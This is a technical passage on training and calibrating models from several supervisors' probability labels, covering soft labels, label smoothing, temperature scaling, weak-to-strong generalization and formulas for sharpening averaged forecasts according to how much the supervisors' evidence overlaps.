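A *soft label* keeps the distribution of votes, while a *hard label* keeps only the majority answer. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on both kinds for three tasks. Soft labels reduced the distance between the predictions and the distribution of human votes by 32% on average. They also raised accuracy against the majority answer from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI, but did not change it significantly on the other two tasks.

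A cheaper way to get less extreme labels is *label smoothing*, which moves a little probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers, by the same amount for every item. In the paper on annotation saturation, Kohli tested whether this can replace real votes. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and at most 0.49 with any amount of smoothing. Heavy smoothing slightly outperformed soft labels on the most ambiguous third of items, but on the clearest third it more than doubled the distance from human opinion. A model can learn which items people disagree about from real votes, but not from a uniform adjustment. About 10 people per item captured most of the improvement in matching the distribution, and 20 to 50 were necessary to rank items by how much people disagree.

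The choice of target affects how a model is checked as well as how it is trained. A model that assigns 62% probability to an answer chosen by 62% of people looks underconfident if the checker counts the majority answer as true. In Kohli's experiment, hard labels produced the best calibration score by that standard, at 0.036 against 0.098 for soft labels, but soft labels did better on every comparison with the full distribution of votes.

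Tao and colleagues show how this leads to unwarranted sharpening. They generated three groups of points and trained a network on the majority labels. The supervisors were unanimous on two groups and split 70–30 on the third. They then applied *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's log odds by a fitted number. Fitting to majority labels gave 0.62, which multiplies the log odds by 1.6. The average calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error against the supervisors' actual distribution rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

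When the target is human opinion, calibration is easy to improve by fitting to individual votes instead of majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, a temperature fitted to majority labels left a calibration error of 4.3% against the human distribution, and one fitted to all the votes left 1.5%. Fitting to one randomly chosen vote per image did just as well, because over thousands of images those votes match the proportions in the full set. Majority labels don't preserve those proportions, however many people vote.

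## Second step: compare what the model sees with what its supervisors saw

When labels are estimates of a fact, a model trained on them may or may not learn their caution. Suppose five doctors estimate the chance of a tumour from a scan and the patient's history, and their averaged labels are too cautious. A model that receives only the scan can still be calibrated. But if the model receives five test results and each doctor saw only one of them, the model copies the labels' caution. Only the second model should be made more confident, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

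### What a model learns from averaged labels

Let x be everything the model sees about a case, and q(x) its output. Many cases share the same x, or nearly the same, but differ in ways the model cannot see, so their averaged labels differ too. Under squared loss, the mean loss over the cases with a given x is

mean of (p̄ − q)² = (variance of the labels at x) + (expected label at x − q)².

The model controls only q, so its best output is the expected label given x. Log loss, which most classifiers use, has the same solution. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) restates the general result for a family of losses that includes both.

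Training on the average judgment is equivalent to training on each supervisor's judgment separately, as long as each case carries the same total weight. Log loss is linear in the label, so the mean loss on reports of 60%, 70% and 80% equals the loss on a single label of 70%. Under squared loss the two differ by the variance of the reports, which the model cannot change. If a hospital sends only worrying scans to extra readers, training on every judgment separately gives those scans more weight and raises the expected label.

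Even the best possible model may fit its labels badly. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) splits the loss of a model trained on a supervisor's probabilities into two parts. One part measures how much the supervisor's probabilities vary among cases that look identical to the model, and no amount of training reduces it. The other is the distance between the model's prediction and the expected label, which more data or a better network can reduce.

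### When the supervisors knew everything the model sees

Suppose each supervisor knew x and perhaps more, and reported the correct probability given all she knew. Write Iᵢ for supervisor i's information. The *law of iterated expectations* says that averaging a well-informed probability over everything the model cannot see gives the correct probability for someone who knows only x:

E[pᵢ | x] = E[P(Y = 1 | Iᵢ) | x] = P(Y = 1 | x).

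This holds for every supervisor, so it holds for their average. The trained model is calibrated, and sharpening harms it.

The coins from the earlier example show how this can happen even with cautious labels. Suppose both supervisors watch the same flip, and each then watches another flip of her own. If all three land heads, both supervisors say 4/5, but someone who had seen all three would say 8/9, so the label is too cautious. Now suppose a model trained on these labels sees only the shared flip. When that flip lands heads, each supervisor's own flip has a 5/6 chance of landing heads too. She says 4/5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so her expected report is 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3, which is exactly right for someone who has seen one head.

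Sharpening a calibrated model by multiplying its forecasts' distance from the base rate by k worsens its Brier score by (k − 1)² times its resolution. That model's resolution is its improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the base rate, so a factor of 1.5 loses a quarter of that improvement.

*PAST* (2026), a paper on training models with supervisors that have information the model lacks, gives an extreme case. The task is to write a string of bits that are all the same. The supervisor knows one random bit in advance and repeats it, so it always succeeds. The model never sees that bit and can't infer it from anything earlier in its own training strings, so its expected label at every position is 50–50. That is the correct probability for the hidden bit, but training changes nothing, and the model still succeeds at a ten-bit string only once in 512 attempts.

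### When each supervisor knew only part of it

If x contains everything a supervisor used, her report is a function of x and there is nothing left to average over. The model then reproduces the averaged label exactly, with the same level of confidence. The table varies what the model sees in the earlier example of two supervisors who each watch a different flip.

| What the model sees | What it learns | Right answer |
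|---|---|---|
| No flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One flip, heads | 11/18 | 2/3 |
| One flip, tails | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both flips, two heads | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Both flips, one head and one tail | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both flips, two tails | 0 | 0 |

The model that sees no flip correctly learns the base rate. When the model sees one flip, one supervisor saw that flip and the other did not. After heads, the first supervisor reports 2/3 and the second reports 5/9 on average, so the model learns the average of those two numbers. This underconfidence adds 0.009 to its Brier score, compared with 0.039 for the model that sees both flips. Multiplying the prediction's distance from one half by 3/2 completely corrects the model that sees one flip, but only partly corrects the model that sees both.

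The caution comes from pooling supervisors who know different things. If only one supervisor labels the cases, and she saw only the first flip, a model that sees both will ignore the second and output 2/3 or 0. These outputs are calibrated. They leave out useful evidence from the second flip, but sharpening them cannot recover it.

Mixed cases follow a simple pattern when the clues are unrelated to one another and each moves the probability up or down by its own amount. A supervisor who hasn't seen a clue reports the same on average whatever the clue says. So if a share c of the supervisors saw a clue, the model gives that clue c times its proper weight. Writing v for the variance that each clue contributes to the correct probability, the best single sharpening factor is

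factor = (sum of c × v) / (sum of c² × v),

with both sums taken over the clues the model sees.

If five supervisors each saw a different clue, every c is 1/5, the factor is 5, and sharpening fully corrects the model. But suppose the model sees a scan that all five doctors read and a blood test that only one of them read, and the two contribute equal variance. The model gives the scan its full weight and the blood test a fifth of its proper weight. The best single factor is 1.15, which makes the scan count slightly too much, leaves the blood test at less than a quarter of its proper weight, and removes only about 4% of the avoidable squared error. Doing better requires correcting the blood test's weight separately, using recorded outcomes.

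Sometimes the model has evidence that no supervisor had. It learns to use that evidence only to the extent that it predicts the supervisors' judgments. Suppose a disease is present in half of all patients, a supervisor has a test that is right 80% of the time, and the model has a different test that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the model's test is positive, the disease is 80% likely. But the supervisor's test is also positive in only 68% of those cases. She reports 80% in those and 20% in the rest, so the model learns her average report, 61%. Its output then has to be sharpened from 61% to 80%, even though there was only one supervisor and she was calibrated.

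All of this depends on what information the supervisors *used*, and what was on their screens is only a guide to that. Like the undergraduates who guessed weights from photographs, five annotators who read the same document as the model may each have noticed a different part of it, and the model then learns an average that is too cautious. The average isn't too cautious if they all absorbed the whole document and also used outside knowledge. The inputs alone can settle whether sharpening is justified only in extreme cases, such as when the model receives a short summary of a file the supervisors studied in full.

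### What training removes and what it keeps

Training on many cases averages out errors that have a mean of zero and that the model cannot predict from x. If a supervisor reports five points too high on one case and five points too low on a similar one, the expected label stays the same.

This changes the advice for cases where all the supervisors see the model's evidence and misread it at random. As calculated earlier, the average of five such reports has to be moved closer to the base rate. A model trained on those averages doesn't need that correction if the errors average zero on the probability scale, because its output is the expected value of the right probability. So a correction factor fitted to the labels can be wrong for the model trained on them.

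Errors of equal size in log odds still pull the average probability toward 50%. In the earlier example, three supervisors' reports averaged 85% when the right probability was 90%. The model learns 85%, and adding more cases or more supervisors with the same kind of errors will not raise that to 90%.

A different loss can remove this compression. Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence from the labels to the model, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends reversing the direction when the supervisor is weak, so that the model concentrates on the supervisor's confident predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the best output under the reversed loss is the mean of the supervisors' log odds, converted back to a probability, which is 90% in the example. The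 model must be trained on the three judgments separately, because the mean log odds can't be calculated from their 85% average.

The reversed loss can make a model overconfident when its supervisors are better informed than it is. Suppose a supervisor correctly says 99.9% for half the cases with a given x and 50% for the other half. The right output for x is about 75%, which ordinary training finds, but the reversed loss gives 97%. Choosing a loss, like choosing a sharpening factor, therefore requires judging whether supervisors' judgments vary because they err or because they know things the model doesn't.

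Under either loss, the model still learns any shared error whose cause it can see. If it can't see the cause, the error becomes a general shift. For example, supervisors might add ten points for half of all patients because of a note in the file that the model doesn't see. If the note is unrelated to anything in x, the model adds five points for everyone. Sharpening doesn't correct this shift, but subtracting five points from every prediction does.

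### Why agreement with the supervisors is a poor test

The model that sees both flips matches every averaged label but is miscalibrated, so a low loss against held-out labels shows that a model has learned to predict the supervisors' judgments, not that it is calibrated. The model that sees only the flip both supervisors watched is calibrated, even though it gives a probability of 2/3 after heads, where the labels are 4/5, 2/5 or 0.

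*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that recalibrating a classifier to averaged, unreliable labels can worsen its calibration. Hanada and Futami trained classifiers on true labels from four datasets, including records of income and credit default. They then simulated two to four annotators who flipped some of the true answers, and fitted three recalibration methods to the averaged annotations. Calibration against the true labels got worse in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On the income data, Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds an intercept, raised the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 6.6 to 12.3 percentage points. When Hanada and Futami first corrected the annotations for estimated error rates, Platt scaling reduced the gap to about 2.4 points.

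Another experiment used real annotators. The task was to tell animals from vehicles in small photographs, each labelled by three people. Recalibrating to the averaged answers cut the calibration error against those answers from 2.8 to 0.45 points but increased it against the reference labels. A larger test set would not have exposed the problem, because the bias is in the expected label.

A model can look too cautious when it is checked against its supervisor's preferred answer, just as it can when checked against majority labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) examines language models that learn from a larger model's outputs. Models that learned only the larger model's top choice for each word were well calibrated when checked against that choice, while those that learned its full distribution looked underconfident by the same standard.

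### Strong models trained by weaker ones

Researchers train capable models on labels from weaker ones, partly to practise for a time when people must supervise models more capable than themselves. The strong model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, a result they call *weak-to-strong generalization*. The derivation above seems to rule this out. Both models usually read the same text, so the supervisor's label is a function of x, and the best-fitting model reproduces that label exactly.

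The strong model improves on its supervisor because it copies the supervisor imperfectly. In their paper on the reversed loss, Yao and colleagues prove that the strong model's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL divergence between the two models, where error is also measured as a KL divergence. The proof assumes that the models training can reach form a convex set, and that this set contains the correct answer. The set is convex in some cases where only a final linear layer is trained. If it also contains a perfect copy of the supervisor, the guaranteed improvement is zero.

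Xu and colleagues dropped the convexity assumption and found that improvement is more likely when the strong model approximates an average over the weak supervisors it might have had. They tested this on product reviews by fine-tuning the same weak model on separate portions of the data and combining the predictions. Strong models trained on the combined predictions had a lower test loss than those trained by a single supervisor, mainly because random variation fell. But most of the loss was bias, meaning error that persists across training runs, and it fell mainly when the strong model was larger.

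#### A bound on calibration error

A companion paper deals directly with calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the strong model's calibration error cannot differ from the supervisor's by more than an amount that depends on their disagreement. For yes-or-no questions, with d for the average KL divergence from the supervisor to the strong model, the bound is

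supervisor's error − √(1 − e⁻ᵈ) ≤ strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error + √(1 − e⁻ᵈ).

When d = 0, the model copies its supervisor exactly, so the two errors are equal. The same holds for a model that copies a panel's averaged label, if every supervisor's report is a function of x, so a model that copies a cautious average has the same calibration error as that average.

The bound loosens quickly as d grows. At d = 0.01, which corresponds to one model assigning a probability of 70% and the other about 63%, it allows the calibration error to change by ten percentage points. The smallest supervisors in the experiments had errors of 4 to 5 points, so unless d is below about 0.0024, the bound cannot rule out that the strong model is perfectly calibrated. It also gives only the size of the error, and sharpening requires knowing its direction.

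The models had to predict which of two responses to a prompt people preferred as less harmful. Yao and colleagues divided the data into three sets of 4,000 examples: one to fine-tune the models on true labels, one for the weak models to label, and one for testing. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, an open model family, with the Pythia models ranging from 70 million to a billion parameters. Stronger supervisors produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to have worse calibration, and as the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a larger supervisor disagrees less with its student but may itself be less calibrated.

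Longer training brought the students closer to their supervisors in both accuracy and calibration. The larger Pythia models became less accurate but better calibrated when supervised by Pythia-70M, which was 92.45% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.049. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its small supervisor, which was 90.95% accurate. The improvement in calibration depended on the supervisor being well calibrated, and a model trained on a cautious panel's judgments would likewise become cautious. The experiments used small, old models and one supervisor at a time, so they test whether students copy their supervisor but not the effect of averaging several supervisors' judgments.

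#### Rewarding confident disagreement

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI added a reward for confidence to the training of strong models. Xu and colleagues describe a loss with two parts. One compares the model's output with the weak label, and the other compares it with the model's own prediction rounded to yes or no. Since log loss is linear in the label, this amounts to training on a weighted average of the weak label and the rounded prediction. With equal weights, if the weak label is 60% and the model leans towards yes, the target is 80%. If the weak label is 40% but the model already leans towards yes from its earlier training, the target is 70%, so the model can keep predicting yes.

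This makes training sharpen the model's judgments by an amount that doesn't depend on what the supervisors knew. A model that would have learned a correct 60% is also pushed to 80%. The aim was to improve accuracy, and the results are mixed. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the confidence reward raised accuracy for all six pairs of models on a difficult set of human preferences, where ordinary training reached 66 to 68%. On an easier set, where ordinary training reached 93 to 96%, the reward lowered accuracy for five of the six. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 language datasets it tried. Of the several changes to training it tested, only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

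Xu and colleagues argue that more confident predictions help a strong model outperform its supervisor, because their upper bound on the model's loss includes the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty. This is a weak argument for sharpening, because other terms in the bound also change when the model becomes more confident, and making an already calibrated model more confident increases its loss.

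They also recommend *reverse cross-entropy*, which is the reversed KL loss without its entropy term. For a fixed label, it is lowest when the model outputs 0% or 100%, whichever is on the same side of 50% as the label. This explains why accuracy in their tests held up even after they shrank the labels very close to 50%. It also means that this loss, used alone, teaches the model which answer is more likely but not how likely it is.

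#### Choosing which supervisors to learn from

*Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from a weak model's internal states whether each of its labels is correct, and trains the strong model only on the labels it predicts are correct. The strong model often performs as well as one trained on true labels. But the selection favours easier cases, which can disturb calibration. If 70% of the cases with a given x are yes, and the filter keeps a larger share of the yes labels than of the no labels, the model learns a probability above 70%. The law of iterated expectations then no longer guarantees calibration, even if every remaining label is correct.

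Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Training filters out the errors that the model cannot represent, but the model learns the rest in full. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, but training on one set leaves the model with an error of 3 and training on the other leaves it with an error of 6. The theory covers squared loss and models that respond linearly to their labels, so that training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing separately trained models.

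Li and Cai also prove that no number of unlabelled cases can settle the choice. They construct two worlds in which two supervisors give identical answers and the trained models are identical, but the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels improves on that supervisor in one world and does worse in the other. Disagreement between supervisors shows how their errors differ but not which errors they share, so true outcomes are needed to detect the shared errors. The number needed depends on how much is still unknown. In simulations, about 100 true labels were enough to tell whether training would help when all the comparisons depended on the same unknown quantity, while 256 unrelated comparisons required 749.

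## How far to sharpen, given what supervisors share

When a model has learned a panel's caution, the size of the correction depends mainly on how closely the supervisors agree across many cases and how reliable each one is alone. The regression slope of the outcome on the averaged label, used earlier to explain why averages are too cautious, combines both into one number.

### A rule from correlation and calibration

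Suppose k supervisors are statistically alike. Their reports all have the same variance V, and any two supervisors' reports correlate at r over many cases. Let b be the slope of the best-fitting straight line for predicting the outcome from one supervisor's reports. A calibrated supervisor has b = 1, while one with b = 0.7 is overconfident. If the base rate is 50%, events she rates at 70% happen about 64% of the time.

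The average's covariance with the outcome is then bV, and its variance is V(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

factor = b × k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The corrected forecast is the base rate plus this factor times the average's distance from the base rate. The table shows the corrected forecast when five supervisors average 70% and the base rate is 50%.

| Correlation r | b = 1 | b = 0.85 | b = 0.7 |
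|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% | 64% |

Calibrated supervisors who correlate at 0.5 have a factor of 1.67, so their 70% becomes 80%. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is only 1.09, and 70% becomes 72%. If the supervisors correlate at 0.8 and b is 0.7, the factor is 0.83, and an average of 70% should come down to 67%. Shared errors tend to produce this combination, because a mistake that everyone makes raises the correlation and lowers b.

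Adding more supervisors of the same kind changes little. At a correlation of 0.5, the factor for calibrated supervisors stays below 2 no matter how large the panel is. In general, the factor for a very large panel approaches b/r, so the panel's average needs sharpening if b is greater than r and softening if b is less than r.

For a trained model, r and b must describe each supervisor's expected report on cases that look the same to the model, because training averages out random errors. When the five supervisors in the earlier example read the same evidence with random errors, their raw reports give a factor of 0.83. But their expected reports are identical and calibrated, so r and b are both 1 and the model needs no correction. One way to estimate expected reports is to train a separate model on each supervisor's labels and compare the outputs.

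The rule is a straight-line approximation, so it is most useful for averages fairly close to the base rate. With r = 0.5 and b = 1, it turns an average of 80% into 100% and 90% into an impossible 117%.

A correction on the log-odds scale can't go past 100%, and it involves the same trade-off between missing information and overconfidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works through the case of two reports with a base rate of one half. The right factor for the average log odds is 2 if the two sources have independent evidence and 1 if they repeat the same evidence. If the evidence is independent but each source exaggerates its log odds by a factor of c, the right factor is 2/c. Two sources with independent evidence that both double their log odds therefore need no correction, because their overconfidence cancels the underconfidence that averaging causes.

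A wrong factor can easily go unnoticed. Tammet and colleagues warn that accuracy at a threshold of one half can't distinguish between rules that give quite different probabilities. For example, reports of 30% and 80% combine into 57% with a factor of 1 and 63% with a factor of 2, and both count as a yes.

### Evidence as a pool that supervisors partly share

Satopää and colleagues, who devised the coin example, also propose a model that connects the correction to what forecasters know. In their model, all the evidence about an event is a pool of many small items, some for it and some against. The strengths of the items are random and normally distributed, and the event happens if they add up to more than zero, so the base rate is one half. They choose the units so that the whole pool has a variance of 1.

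Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool and adds up what she sees. Call her sum x. The items she hasn't seen have a variance of 1 − δ, and the event happens unless they outweigh x in the other direction. She therefore reports

p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Running Φ backwards turns a probability into a *probit*, which is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 1.28 for 90%. Like log odds, probits have no upper or lower limit.

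The other quantity in the model is λ, the share of one forecaster's evidence that any other forecaster also has. With N forecasters, the right correction multiplies their average probit by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

Here γ is given by the straight-line rule for calibrated supervisors, with λ in place of r. The square roots adjust for the uncertainty that remains after combining the evidence.

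For example, five forecasters (N = 5) might all say 70% when each has seen a fifth of the pool (δ = 0.2) and shares half of that with each colleague (λ = 0.5).

1. Each must have seen evidence that adds up to 0.52 × √0.8, or about 0.47.
2. γ is 1.67, so the best estimate of the total evidence is 0.47 × 1.67, or about 0.78.
3. The variance still unexplained is 1 − 0.2 × 1.67, or 0.67, compared with 0.8 for one forecaster alone.
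4. The combined probit is 0.78/√0.67, or about 0.96, which is a probability of 83%.

The probit factor is 1.83. If the forecasters share 90% of their evidence instead, γ is 1.09, the factor is 1.10, and a 70% forecast becomes only 72%. These forecasts match the straight-line rule because, with δ = 0.2, the reports correlate at almost exactly λ. The Gaussian model and the straight-line rule differ when reports are further from the base rate. When all five forecasters say 90% and λ is 0.5, the Gaussian model gives 99%, while the straight-line rule gave 117%.

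A sharpening factor means little unless its scale is stated. For example, moving a forecast from 70% to 83% multiplies its distance from 50% by 1.65 in probability, 1.82 in probits and 1.87 in log odds.

The overlap between forecasters matters more than how much each one knows. With the overlap λ fixed at 0.5, raising each forecaster's knowledge δ from 0.05 to 0.3 raises the probit factor from 1.70 to 1.97 and the corrected forecast from 81% to 85%. Satopää and colleagues suggest that averages from elite forecasting teams need little sharpening because their members know a great deal and share most of it. In the model, only the sharing reduces the correction, since more knowledge with the same overlap increases it. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because people who have each seen most of the evidence must have seen much of the same evidence. Two forecasters who each see three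 quarters of the pool have at least two thirds of their evidence in common.

#### How often sharpening helps

Satopää and colleagues also compare the average probit with the forecast of an imaginary oracle who has all the forecasters' combined evidence. They prove that, unless the forecasters all use the same evidence, the oracle's forecast is more than 50% likely to be on the same side of one half as the average and further from one half. A small push away from one half is therefore more likely to move the average towards the oracle's forecast than away from it.

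The probability that an average needs sharpening may be only slightly above 50%. Suppose again that five forecasters each see a fifth of the pool, and that any evidence two of them share is shared by all five. Under the model, the probability is 68% when they share half their evidence and 57% when they share 90%. So even when they share only half, about a third of the averages are already too extreme or on the wrong side of one half. Sharpening every average by the same factor can therefore improve forecasts overall while making many of them worse.

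The result doesn't determine how far to sharpen the average, and it compares the average with the oracle's forecast, not with actual outcomes. It also assumes a base rate of one half and calibrated forecasters, so it gives no reason to sharpen the average of a panel whose members share errors.

### Why the base rate is the reference point

When the base rate isn't one half, the correction must include it. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a general formula that first converts each report to a scale such as probits. For k similar experts whose information correlates at r, each converted report gets a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)r), and the base rate gets whatever weight makes the total equal 1. With five experts and r = 0.5, each report gets a weight of 1/3 and the base rate gets −2/3. Each report already includes the base rate, so adding them counts it too heavily, and the negative weight removes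 the excess. A probit or log-odds formula without this term assumes that the base rate is one half.

An example in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Two people forecast rain over a long period divided into three equal parts. One gives a 1/3 chance of rain every day in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. The other gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the last two. If both are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in each of the first and last parts and never in the middle, so the base rate is 4/9.

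When the forecasters disagree, their average is 1/2 and the right forecast is 2/3. When they both say 1/3, the right forecast is 0. Their reports have a correlation of −0.5, so the straight-line rule gives a factor of 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4. Multiplying the average's distance from 4/9 by 4 gives the right forecast every day. If the distance were measured from 1/2 instead, an average of 1/2 would stay at 1/2 whatever the factor.

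The straight-line rule is also exact in Lichtendahl and colleagues' example of two loan analysts, whose separate pairs of defaults justify 3/4 each and 5/6 together. With n records per analyst and k analysts, each report gets a weight of (2 + n)/(2 + kn), where the 2 reflects their shared starting belief that every default rate is equally likely. Here each report has a weight of 2/3 and the base rate of 1/2 has a weight of −1/3:

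2/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 3/4 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

This is the same as multiplying the average's distance from the base rate by 4/3. The straight-line rule gives the same factor, because the two analysts' reports correlate at n/(n + 2), or 0.5, even though they share no records. With 98 records each, the correlation is 0.98 and the factor is 1.01. The correlation between supervisors' reports includes this kind of agreement, which a developer would miss by asking only whether they used the same sources.

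### When the best forecast is closer to the base rate

Even calibrated supervisors sometimes produce an average that is too extreme. Suppose each analyst in the loan example still sees two records, but one record is the same for both. If one analyst says 3/4 and the other says 1/2, the first must have seen two defaults, so the shared record is a default. The second must have seen that default and one repaid loan. Together they have seen two defaults in three records, which justifies a forecast of 3/5, or 60%. Their average is 62.5%, which is farther from the base rate of 50%.

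If all the records were separate, the same two reports would imply three defaults in four records, and the right forecast would be 67%. Sharing a single record changes the correction from sharpening to softening, because both reports include the shared default and the decision-maker should count it only once.

This is consistent with the proof that an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious overall. With one shared record, the best forecast is more extreme than the average in half of all cases, less extreme in a third and the same in a sixth. The reports correlate at 0.75, so the best single factor for sharpening the average is 1.14. When both analysts say 3/4, this factor moves the average from 75% to 79%, closer to the right answer of 80%. But it also raises the 62.5% average to 64% when the right answer is 60%. Someone who can see the separate reports can treat the two kinds of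 case differently, which no correction of the average alone can do reliably.

Softening can be right even without shared evidence, because distances in probability can misrepresent the strength of evidence. In another of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, two experts estimate the chance that a new product will make a profit, and the base rate is about 19%. Suppose one expert's data raise her estimate to 36% and the other's lower his to 11%. Their average is 23.5%, but the best forecast is 21.9%. The upward move was about twice as large as the downward one in percentage points, but only about one and a half times as large in probits, because the same evidence changes a probability less as it approaches zero. The average therefore gives too much weight to the favorable data.

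Overconfidence is a separate reason to soften the averages, and probably a more common one with real supervisors. In both of Lichtendahl and colleagues' examples, the experts are calibrated, and softening is right only for particular combinations of reports. But if b is low enough, the whole set of averages needs softening.

#### Two tests on real records

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method by combining the forecasts of three statistical models: a regularised logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. They used two datasets. One had 1,056,724 home loans that the American mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other had 72,983 used cars bought by the retailer Carvana, of which 12.3% were defective. The combining methods learned from the models' predictions on data that the models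 had not trained on.

The table gives the log score, which is the average log loss on new cases. Lower is better.

| Method | Loan defaults | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Weighted average with an S-shaped correction | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log-odds method without a base-rate term | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
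| Lichtendahl and colleagues' method | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their method had the best score on both datasets. It sharpened the plain average, moving it away from the base rate, for 79.6% of loans and 81.3% of cars, and softened it for the rest. But most of its advantage over the plain average came from weighting the models differently. XGBoost alone outperformed the plain average, and an average with fitted weights closed most of the remaining gap to their method. Lichtendahl and colleagues also chose the shape of their curve by its score on the held-out data, which gives their method a small advantage. They describe the results as evidence that the method is plausible, not superior.

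These forecasts needed little sharpening. The fitted weights add up to 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars, on scales close to ordinary probability. The straight-line rule would give a similar factor for three calibrated models whose forecasts correlate at about 0.9, which is plausible because all three used the same columns of data. When the factor is this small, the reference point has little effect. The log-odds method's nearly equal score therefore isn't evidence that the base rate can be ignored when the correction is large.

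### Choosing a factor when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes a developer has only averaged labels and no record of how often individual supervisors agreed. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) look for a sharpening factor that performs reasonably well however much the experts' knowledge overlaps. They score a forecast by how much it reduces squared error compared with always giving the base rate, divided by the reduction available to someone who knew everything the experts knew. A score of 1 means the forecast does as well as that person could, and 0 means it does no better than the base rate.

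Without some restriction on what the experts know, no method can guarantee a score above 0. Suppose two experts each see a separate fair coin flip, and the event happens if the flips differ (the XOR function). Each expert correctly says 50%, whichever result she sees. Together they know the answer, but their reports contain none of that knowledge, so no sharpening factor can recover it.

The XOR example works because the experts' information is complementary, with each flip useless until you also know the other. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore study information with diminishing returns, where another expert's evidence adds less the more you already know. Under the simplest version of this condition, picking one of five experts at random guarantees a score of at least 0.2.

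No method can guarantee more than that, because the simple condition still allows a disguised form of the XOR problem. Cryptographers can divide a secret among five people so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing. Suppose the number of people required is chosen at random from one to five. Each additional person adds the same amount of information on average, which satisfies the condition. But four times out of five, more than one person is required, and everyone's individual forecast is just the base rate.

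Neyman and Roughgarden rule this out with a stronger condition called *projective substitutes*. It requires that, for any two groups of experts, one group can predict the other's combined forecast at least as accurately after both groups learn what some further expert knows. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that the condition holds whenever the quantity being forecast is a sum of independent pieces, each known to some of the experts, however their knowledge overlaps.

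Under this condition, averaging five experts guarantees a score of at least 0.336. No method that ignores the base rate can guarantee more than 0.360. If the base rate is known, multiplying the average's distance from it by 1.53 raises the guarantee to 0.412. With two experts, the best factor is 1.29, which raises the guarantee from 0.706 to 0.760, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other method can do better. As the number of experts increases, the recommended factor approaches √3, or about 1.73.

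The factor stays small because it has to work whether experts share all of their information or none of it. The next table shows how much accuracy is lost to this compromise when five experts forecast a sum of independent, normally distributed signals.

| What the experts know | Score of the average | Score with a factor of 1.53 | Best factor and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one separate signal | 0.36 | 0.52 | 5, scoring 1.00 |
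| Each has one separate signal and one that all share | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.67, scoring 0.56 |
| All have the same information | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1, scoring 1.00 |

When the experts all have the same information, sharpening by 1.53 loses 28% of the improvement the plain average would have achieved. When their information is entirely separate, sharpening improves on the average but recovers only about half of what they know. In the middle case, where the shared and separate signals are equally informative, it comes very close to the best possible score of 0.56. Neyman uses this case to show that even someone who knows exactly how the experts' information overlaps may be unable to do better, because the reports don't indicate how much of each forecast came from the shared signal.

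The worst-case factor is therefore a sensible default only for someone who knows very little about the supervisors. The straight-line rule would give the same factor for five calibrated supervisors whose reports correlate at about 0.57. Under squared error, the worst-case factor outperforms plain averaging if the right factor is above 1.26, the midpoint between 1 and 1.53. That requires a correlation below about 0.74 for five calibrated supervisors, or below about 0.44 for five overconfident ones with b = 0.7. Five language models that often make the same mistakes could easily be too correlated for the worst-case factor to outperform plain averaging.

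Levy and Razin (2021), in *A maximum likelihood approach to combining forecasts*, analyse a different response to unknown overlap. Their decision-maker considers every way the forecasts could have arisen and adopts the explanation that makes them most likely. Correlated sources are more likely than independent ones to produce a particular set of agreeing forecasts, so she treats moderate forecasts as noisy versions of the most extreme forecast on the same side of the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, she combines five forecasts of 70% into 70%, but she combines forecasts of 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, which also average 70%, into 85%.

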